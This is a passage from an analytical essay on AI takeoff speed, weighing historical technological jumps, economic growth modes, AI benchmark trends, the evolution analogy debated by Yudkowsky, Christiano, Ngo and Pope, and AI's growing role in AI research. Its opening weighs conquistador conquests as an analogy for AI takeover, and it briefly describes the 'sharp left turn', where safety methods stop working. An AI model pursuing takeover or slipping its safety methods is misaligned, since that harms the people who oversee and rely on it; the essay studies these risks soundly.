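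Other conditions that made these conquests possible may be missing today. A reader replying to Kokotajlo asked why small groups no longer take over countries this way, and suggested that powerful states would punish them and that there is less to gain. Defenders can also learn from what happened to other societies, which the Incas had no chance to do. Dutch traders had warned Japan's government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country to open its ports. Japan gave way on trade but remained independent, although the Americans weren't trying to conquer it.

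The largest difference from the AI case is that the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had horses, steel and experience, all of which their opponents could in principle have acquired, and Manco Inca's men did learn to ride. So these conquests are evidence about small advantages between equally intelligent groups, and can't show what a jump in intelligence would do. Kokotajlo argues that a larger advantage should make takeover easier still. But he concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that "perhaps" greater intelligence would make up for this. None of the three cases tests that suggestion. Cortés knew what had happened in the Caribbean because Spaniards had been there, and Montezuma could not have worked it out from Tenochtitlan, however intelligent he was.

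## How often technology and economic growth have jumped

Researchers can check how often technological progress leaps ahead of its earlier pace, because engineers have recorded speeds, heights and temperatures for centuries. They can't do the same for how often small armies conquer empires, because nobody has listed all the attempts. If technological leaps are rare, anyone who expects a fast takeoff needs a reason why AI would be an exception.

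### Measuring a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, Katja Grace and three colleagues measured each jump by how many years early it came:

jump = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the old record

Suppose the record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years. They called it "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it. Catching up doesn't count, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, so the formula gives zero if nothing improves for a century and one invention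 then makes up the lost ground.

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a converted bomber at 106 knots. The fastest passenger liner in 1909 averaged about 26 knots, and the record had been rising by roughly 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, liners would have needed about 360 years to gain another 80 knots. The flight came ten years later, about 350 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts puts the figure at 351 years.

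That figure depends on the shape assumed for the old trend. The record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to 26 knots in 1909, which can also be read as growth of about 1.35% a year. A forecaster who expected that rate to continue would have found the flight only about 95 years early, just short of "large". *Description vs simulated prediction* argues that both readings are legitimate. Steamship speeds turned out to follow a straight line, but people at the time would have seen a steepening curve, and their forecasts would have been less wrong than a straight-line forecast.

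### Ten large jumps

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events produced them all:

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
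| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
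| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not cause a jump in the measures studied. Penicillin made treatment for syphilis much less unpleasant, but US deaths from the disease were falling fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that two measures of AI progress were also smooth. The ratings of chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labeling contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image labeling, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier data.

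The 32% figure is an upper bound for similar technologies, because Grace and her colleagues went looking for jumps, and trends that nobody suspects of jumping should jump less often. They gathered about 90 suggestions, some by offering a bounty, and pursued those for which they could find data. The bound is loose, since nobody knows how much this selection raised it, and some of the trends covered periods too short to catch every jump. The figure also counts jumps at any point in a trend's recorded history, which often runs to centuries. Each trend averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or roughly a 2% chance of one over 20 years.

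Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After some reading on each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him 4 in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to 10%. For technologies that do jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year.

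His sample is fairer, but his judgments are rougher because he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that he thought had plausibly made a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. That is consistent with his guess of a third, though seven cases are a weak check. For AI, he raised his estimate to about 30%, at 2% a year, but admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

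### What produces a jump

The transatlantic flight of 1919 sharply raised the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, without any sudden improvement in aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross, roughly 1,600 miles. The record then rose by 16 years' worth of gains in speed at once.

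Missiles crossed a similar threshold. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its path has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far above the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. The first one with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI could have a similar threshold. A system that does most steps of a research project may barely speed it up while people still have to do the rest, but may speed it up enormously once it can do every step.

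Other jumps came from newly discovered physics. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because splitting atomic nuclei releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that this jump equaled more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, even under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

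Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per kilogram in a single step, but they took several more years to become good value for money. In 2014 dollars, each extra wartime bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. If the cost of the whole program is spread over the first nine bombs, the figure rises to $111,000. By 1950, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, nuclear weapons had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

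Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mean a different jump from the one in explosive power. As a pile of uranium grows, it goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. This jump happens inside one device and is closer to the idea of an AI that suddenly starts improving itself. AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction caused the leap in explosive power, so the historical record of explosives is little evidence for the comparison.

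The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, surely far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But the prospect of a jump may have been as much a cause of the spending as a result of it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that governments had no reason to spend small sums every year once physicists saw that only a huge effort would work.

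Jumps were much more common in particular product features, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to what people wanted. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, and everything else averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built either one earlier if anybody had wanted it. Companies compete hard over the general ability of AI systems, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps of this sort.

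Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The clearest case is the record temperature for superconductors, which rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress.

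### Two speed-ups in the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the whole economy has changed pace in this way. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. The version he prefers has three "modes", each with its own steady rate of growth:

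| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

He joined two modes with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old mode and the new one. The new mode takes over abruptly when *a* is high and slowly when it is near zero. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which aided farming. Output now doubles only about every 15 years because, in this model, the world is still partway through the slow change to industry.

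Hanson then asked how fast the economy would double after another speed-up of the same size. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 144 or 246, the factors of the earlier speed-ups, gives 2.3 or 1.3 weeks. In his example, a new mode first noticeably raises growth in 2041, and by 2047 it has multiplied the economy by more than all the growth since two million BC. He thinks machines that replace most human labor could cause such a speed-up.

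The obvious weakness is that there are only two transitions to compare, so the similar size of their speed-ups may be a pattern or a coincidence. Hanson adds a comparison with animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but brain size isn't economic output. His method also predicts timing poorly. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as either of the two before it, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting growth gives 2067 or 2075.

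In a later version of the paper, Hanson concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days. In a popular 2008 article quoted by Econlib (2008), he predicts growth 60 to 250 times faster, with the doubling time falling from 15 years to between a week and a month. Those figures don't match, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. His range follows only if the starting point is the model's doubling time of 6.3 years.

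Hanson tested his approach by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. One version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. These are respectable results, but industry was already well established by 1900, so the test shows that the curves can follow a growth mode already in progress, which is easier than forecasting a new one. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he also counts it in his favor that archaeologists have turned against the idea of a sudden human revolution 50,000 years ago, since his model does not allow for one, but neither does a theory of steady acceleration.

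That theory is the main rival to his. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doubling times of output since the year 0 as 1,000 years, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this view, growth sped up because the economy got bigger, and there were no separate modes. The growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, so in practice growth must depart from the curve before then. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* estimates *B* at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, which makes each doubling take about 68% as long as the one before.

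Hanson tried a curve of this type and found that it missed by 10% on average, while his own curve missed by 1.7%. But his curve has eight adjustable numbers, and adding more always allows a closer fit. Both sides use the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, so the dispute resembles the one over Gingerich's skulls, where the same data could support bursts or steady growth. The commenter finds episodes of acceleration plausible but thinks the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to settle much.

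Growth hasn't accelerated lately on either account. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and the next took 20. Open Philanthropy attributes this to falling birth rates. From the late nineteenth century, richer societies stopped having more children, which broke the feedback between population and knowledge. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that machines able to replace human workers could change this, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise children. Economic history gives a reason to expect much faster growth if AI can replace workers, but it offers little help in judging when that will happen.

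### Does innovation come in lumps?

Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up abruptly, but he doubts that one invention or one team will race ahead of everyone else. These views are compatible because thousands of firms could each make small improvements much faster than before. His doubts concern lumpiness, the extent to which total progress comes from a few large advances.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues that progress comes mostly from small advances. The most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the spread looks the same in every academic field. Similarly, in technical records such as the speed and efficiency of the best locomotive since about 1800, the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths out its effect. He considers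 AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, a jump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Suppose general AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year. If it needs 100 equal steps, each equally unpredictable, the fast and slow steps mostly cancel out. The typical error shrinks from 200 years to 200 ÷ √100, or 20 years, and arrival next year is practically impossible. Small steps can still come quickly, though, so low lumpiness doesn't mean AI is far off.

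Citations are weak evidence here because they measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it improves a machine's performance. AI Impacts offers more direct evidence: in the trends it studied, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average, and for 38% even in trends that had such a jump. Since the researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, these figures mostly support Hanson, but exceptions can be enormous, as nuclear weapons were.

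Hanson says he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in design between the brains of humans and other primates. Lancaster's evidence on the structure of human neurons slightly supports such a difference, but Hanson reads the research as showing several modest improvements.

### AI's own record

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the pace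 since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so it rose once and has held roughly steady since.

By AI Impacts' method, GPT-6 Astra is hardly a jump. It gained 17 points on GPT-5 in 13 months, almost exactly in line with the current trend. Even counting the whole period since April 2024 as one jump puts AI only about two years ahead, because its gain of about 36 points in 2.4 years would have taken 4.5 years at the earlier pace.

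However, in a field that moves this fast, only a very large jump meets the test. A ten-year jump at the current pace would be 150 points, and only 41 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra. A leap in AI could leave governments and companies no time to react and still be too small to count.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that it has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Both trends got steeper, as Epoch's did,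 and no single model is far above either trend.

But METR can no longer measure the strongest systems properly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours". A correction in March 2026 had already cut some recent figures by up to 20%. METR couldn't detect a tenfold jump in time horizons since the spring with its current tasks.

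Individual benchmarks do leap, and arithmetic explains much of it. A common way to relate a model's score to its ability is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *k* is how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. Suppose *k* is 0.4 per index point. A model 7.4 points below the test's difficulty scores 5%, and one 7.4 points above it scores 95%. At 15 points a year, ability covers that distance in about a year, without speeding up at all. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed roughly this course. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch had corrected the problems in between. Such climbs are common partly because people design new benchmarks to be too hard for existing models.

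The effect is stronger for tasks with many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time. A similar effect may partly explain why the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months of its release.

A steady index is therefore only partly reassuring. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people can often predict how high a line on a graph will go without knowing what will happen when it gets there. Before 1919, the speed and range of aircraft improved year by year, and somebody plotting both could have predicted the Atlantic crossing, but only because the width of the ocean was known. But nobody knows how high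 Epoch's index would have to go before an AI could do without people.

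## Whether AI development resembles human evolution

Graphs of past progress can't show whether AI is close to a threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. People who expect such a threshold usually reason from human evolution, so their case depends on whether developers improve AI in roughly the way natural selection improved hominin brains.

### What modest changes to brains bought

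Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for the resemblance in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks whether each gain in intelligence is harder to get than the last. If it is, an AI that improved itself would soon stall. He thinks hominin evolution shows no sign that gains became harder.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if gains had become steeply harder. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers, so he also relies on charts of brain size, which look to him like a straight or slightly steepening line. Gingerich's skulls don't show a slowdown either, at least until about 10,000 years ago.

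Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's heavy use of energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favor a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms (the procedures a brain or program uses to process information) made extra brain tissue more valuable.

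Brains would nearly have stopped evolving if the benefit of each improvement had collapsed, because mutations with small benefits rarely spread and do so slowly. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and would take about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the spread would take over two million years.

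This limit applies to reproductive benefits, which may differ from gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominins preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny difference in ability could have led to a large difference in number of offspring. He is less convincing when he argues that other species should have caught up with humans if gains had become harder, because Neanderthals arguably did catch up.

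How much of this applies to AI depends on what the extra brain tissue contributed. Yudkowsky thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in their algorithms. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so the change should have taken much less time if *Australopithecus* had needed only a brain four times as large. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are evidence that size mattered more. On either view, hominins didn't need a hundredfold increase in hardware. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI could make large gains on existing computers.

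He adds that more computing power alone might set off rapid self-improvement, and compares this to a nuclear pile. Suppose that one unit of improvement lets an AI find *k* more units, which let it find *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

which is 2 units when *k* is 0.5 and 10 units when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the gains keep growing until something else runs out. Better hardware makes every algorithm more useful, so it could push *k* past 1, just as adding more of the same uranium bricks can make a pile go critical. Yudkowsky sees very little way to estimate how likely this is.

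Recent AI progress counts against the simplest version of the idea. If developers tripled their computing power every year, they increased it about 47-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, far more than the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. Epoch's index shows no single leap in that time. But an AI with *k* slightly below 1 would also improve without a leap, so there could still be a threshold further on.

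### Christiano's argument from selection

The best-known reply comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a short period of separate evolution, but gives a different reason for it. His argument has five steps:

1. Chimpanzees are bad at technology, science and culture, but selection hardly rewarded their ancestors for those abilities.
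2. Selection acts mainly on individuals and can't look ahead. A group may benefit enormously when its members pass on knowledge, but the individual who passes it on benefits much less.
3. A fairly simple change could therefore have made chimpanzee-like apes much better at culture, without selection ever favoring it.
4. Once such abilities began to pay, they improved quickly, and from a distance this looks like a leap.
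5. Developers, by contrast, reward usefulness all along, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Before people have incredibly powerful AI, they will have AI that is merely very powerful.

The history of technology gives this some support, because jumps were much rarer in measures close to what people wanted than in particular product features.

Christiano also argues that the more plausible his explanation was beforehand, the less the human precedent shows about intelligence itself. Suppose one theory holds that intelligence always advances in leaps, which would make the human surge certain. A rival theory holds that intelligence advances smoothly when something selects for it, but that changing selection had a 50% chance of producing the human surge anyway. Observing the surge then only doubles the odds in favor of the first theory, so someone who began by giving it a 20% chance should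 move to about 33%.

Christiano also offers a test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Output now takes about 20 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because their intelligence isn't general enough. The task requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that none of our ancestors practiced. Selection rewarded humans for things like chipping hand-axes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could later design reactors. He concluded that a small number of genetic changes must have made humans capable in many fields at once, whatever selection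 was rewarding. He thinks developers could come across similar changes in AI.

He also said that a slightly weaker AI could come first without being of much use, just as the first nuclear pile was no use as a source of power an hour before it went critical. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by setting evolution aside because AI is different, and then treating smooth progress as the default.

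This last criticism is partly right. Christiano's argument weakens the evidence for a jump, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth. He needs other evidence for that, such as the rarity of jumps in technology.

So far, though, useful systems have come before fully general ones, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that training on huge amounts of data had made AI more general, but shallower, than an animal at a similar stage. Language models have since taken over much of the work of writing software, although other parts of the job still require people. Christiano's economic test hasn't settled anything yet. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep world output on trend until the world ends abruptly, so ordinary growth before then wouldn't count against him.

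### Could developers overlook something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo questions whether developers will do better than evolution did. He splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

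Ngo then considers why no other animal has advanced culture, and gives the chance that each of three explanations is the most important:

- Culture isn't very useful to animals without near-human thinking and social skills (40%).
- Selection doesn't directly favor it in such animals (45%).
- It is too complex for them to evolve (15%).

Only the 45% explanation supports Christiano's view. The others suggest that culture became useful, or possible, once hominins had enough other abilities. An AI might cross a similar threshold even if developers had rewarded usefulness from the beginning.

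Such a threshold could arise from the way skills are copied. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first mistake comes on average at copy number 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). That is the 10th copy when *p* is 90%, the 20th when it is 95% and the 100th when it is 99%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a skill last much longer. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so skills may become durable one after another as learners improve, and the total amount of culture could still grow gradually.

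Ngo also doubts that evolution could have gone long without selecting for culture if culture was useful. Animals evolved other behavior that helps the group, often by helping relatives first, and the biologist Kevin Laland thinks language may have started among relatives too.

As for developers, they have overlooked important ideas before. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple versions. Ngo asks whether anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could greatly benefit chimpanzees, and he suspects not. He gives three reasons why AI might jump even though most technologies don't:

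- **Growing computing power:** a good idea may do more on bigger computers. If an idea doubles what each unit of computing power achieves, it adds 10 units of output on a computer that produced 10, and 1,000 on one that produced 1,000. The later developers find it, the larger the jump.
- **Poor understanding:** developers don't know in much detail how a trained neural network works, which makes it easier to miss an important idea.
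- **Indirect rewards:** developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope for the rest, as they did with GPT-3, an earlier model of OpenAI's. Abilities that nobody directly rewards could then appear suddenly, as they did in evolution.

The point about indirect rewards is the most damaging to Christiano's argument, because it challenges his claim that developers select for usefulness at all. He can reply that developers choose among finished systems partly by how useful they are, even if the training algorithm rewards something else. Ngo also mentions, in Christiano's favor, that an AI with serious weaknesses can still be valuable because people can fill the gaps in what it can do, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive.

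If Christiano's argument needs both claims, and they are independent, Ngo's figures imply a 15% chance that it is right. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He considers the whole discussion speculative, and calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

### What would settle it

The most direct test of Christiano's account would be to breed apes or monkeys for their ability to learn from each other and measure how their culture developed. Steady progress would support Christiano, while a long period of little change followed by a surge would suggest that culture has a threshold of its own. Ngo imagines a few thousand years of strong selection on chimpanzees, which is too long for a real experiment, but researchers could try something similar with simulated animals.

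Researchers can more easily study whether developers overlook simple changes. They could take each major advance in AI and run it on the computers of five or ten years earlier. If it works well there, developers could have had it sooner, and the size of the improvement shows how much they missed. If it works only on recent computers, nobody overlooked anything useful. Finding many simple, powerful ideas that developers could have used years earlier would support Ngo's argument.

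AI researchers neglected neural networks for long periods. Yet AlexNet, which revived interest in them, was only a few years ahead of a poorly documented trend. Since correcting one of the field's best-known oversights produced such a small jump, correcting others may too. However, developers have far more computing power now than in 2012, so a new idea could produce a larger jump.

### Did culture cause the whole surge?

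Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, goes further than Christiano. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that the human surge had a specific cause that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once, while the methods that kept it safe stop working.

Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die because they pass on little besides their genes. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two small learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes a single update to the species. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that adds over 100,000 updates per generation. These numbers are guesses, and the comparison assumes that an update in one brain is worth at least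 as much as a generation of selection. But they show why progress could speed up enormously once hominins began to pass on what they learned, even if their brains were improving only gradually.

According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning. They already spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, and little on searching for better designs in the way evolution did. They usually train each new model from scratch, which loses what went into the old ones, but the loss is limited because each generation uses far more computing power than the one before. All the earlier training runs together add up to 11% of the new one if each run is ten times as large as the last, and 50% if each is three times as large. Recovering all of that would help, but it wouldn't make progress 100,000 times faster.

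Developers can also train a model on the writings of billions of people from the start. Early hominins, by contrast, had little accumulated knowledge to learn from, so better learners gained little, and without better learners the knowledge didn't accumulate.

Ten years before Pope, Yudkowsky considered a very similar objection in a 2013 paper. He grants that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have brought humans a one-time gain, which better brains alone would not repeat. But he doubts that such a young species has already gained most of the benefit. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, whereas AIs could copy a complete skill exactly, or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also points out that the printing press seems to have done more for civilization than writing did, which would be odd if humans had gained nearly everything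 at the first step. Still, he accepts that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot.

He also doubts that culture could have done it alone. Even if engineers connected chimpanzees' brains so that the animals could transfer skills directly, he thinks they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

Another reply is that AI does have a gap like the one Pope describes. Developers usually fix a model's internal numbers before releasing it, so the model loses whatever it works out during a task unless someone saves the result. A model that kept learning from millions of simultaneous tasks, and shared the lessons among its copies, might improve abruptly. But the loss is much smaller than it was for early hominins, because developers can save the results and train the next model on them.

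Pope is therefore probably right about the main cause of the surge, but he goes too far in saying that evolution is no evidence about the pace of AI. That follows only if culture explains the whole surge, and culture required some change in the brain, though nobody knows how small that change was.

*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (Berglund 2020) draws a more useful conclusion from the same history than Pope did three years later. Human progress surged when people's way of improving changed from biological to cultural evolution. The precedent therefore supports a jump in AI only if AI's way of improving also changes, not if AI merely becomes more capable. Berglund suggests this could happen if AIs repeatedly improve their own design or coordinate with each other at high speed.

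Pope agrees that a fast takeoff could happen if AI began to contribute more to AI research than people do, or gathered its own training data. He expects this to be less abrupt than the human surge and easier to manage, because researchers can already experiment with both processes. But AI research could be more powerful than culture. Culture gave people better knowledge while their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI that does AI research can help design a better successor.

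### AI that does AI research

Companies already use AI for much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

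These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The share also can't keep rising at the same pace. It doubled almost five times in six months, from 1% to 26%, and two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Claude leading 26% of the work also doesn't make research 26% faster. If a fraction *f* of a project stops taking any time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast for *f* = 0.26, 5 times for 0.8, and 100 times for 0.99, so the largest gains would come with the last few percent. Anthropic's actual speedup could be lower than 1.35 times, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or higher, since Claude helps with the rest.

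OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. Its post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days for, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

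There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable to AI. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show much about how often AI would fail, but they suggest that judging what makes a good result is harder for AI than writing the code.

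More activity doesn't always mean more results, either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

The loop sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to at least as much improvement in the next, which is Yudkowsky's condition that *k* be at least 1. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) find that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI's recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Both can be right, because a loop with *k* at 0.3 speeds up progress but still depends on people to keep it going. Epoch's index stayed on trend while Claude's share of the work at Anthropic was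 climbing, which also suggests that the loop is still weak. However, research takes months to reach a released model, so the effect of this summer's automation may not be visible yet.

Even a strong feedback loop could run into delays. Yudkowsky notes that Intel couldn't have developed chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. AI can shorten the thinking between experiments, but a two-month training run still takes two months unless someone finds more chips or a method that needs less compute. Human culture had similar limits, and existed for a very long time before it produced an industrial economy.

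AI research is therefore the best candidate for the change that Berglund's condition requires, but it hasn't yet had the effect that culture had on humans. The comparison with evolution is a reason to watch *k* closely, but it helps very little in predicting when *k* might pass 1.

### Similarities and differences

The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others, and each bears on a different conclusion:

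| | Human evolution | AI development | Conclusion it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity:** trial and error | Selection kept genes that helped, without any plan | Training keeps changes that raise a score, and developers understand few of the details | Whether unplanned abilities could appear suddenly |
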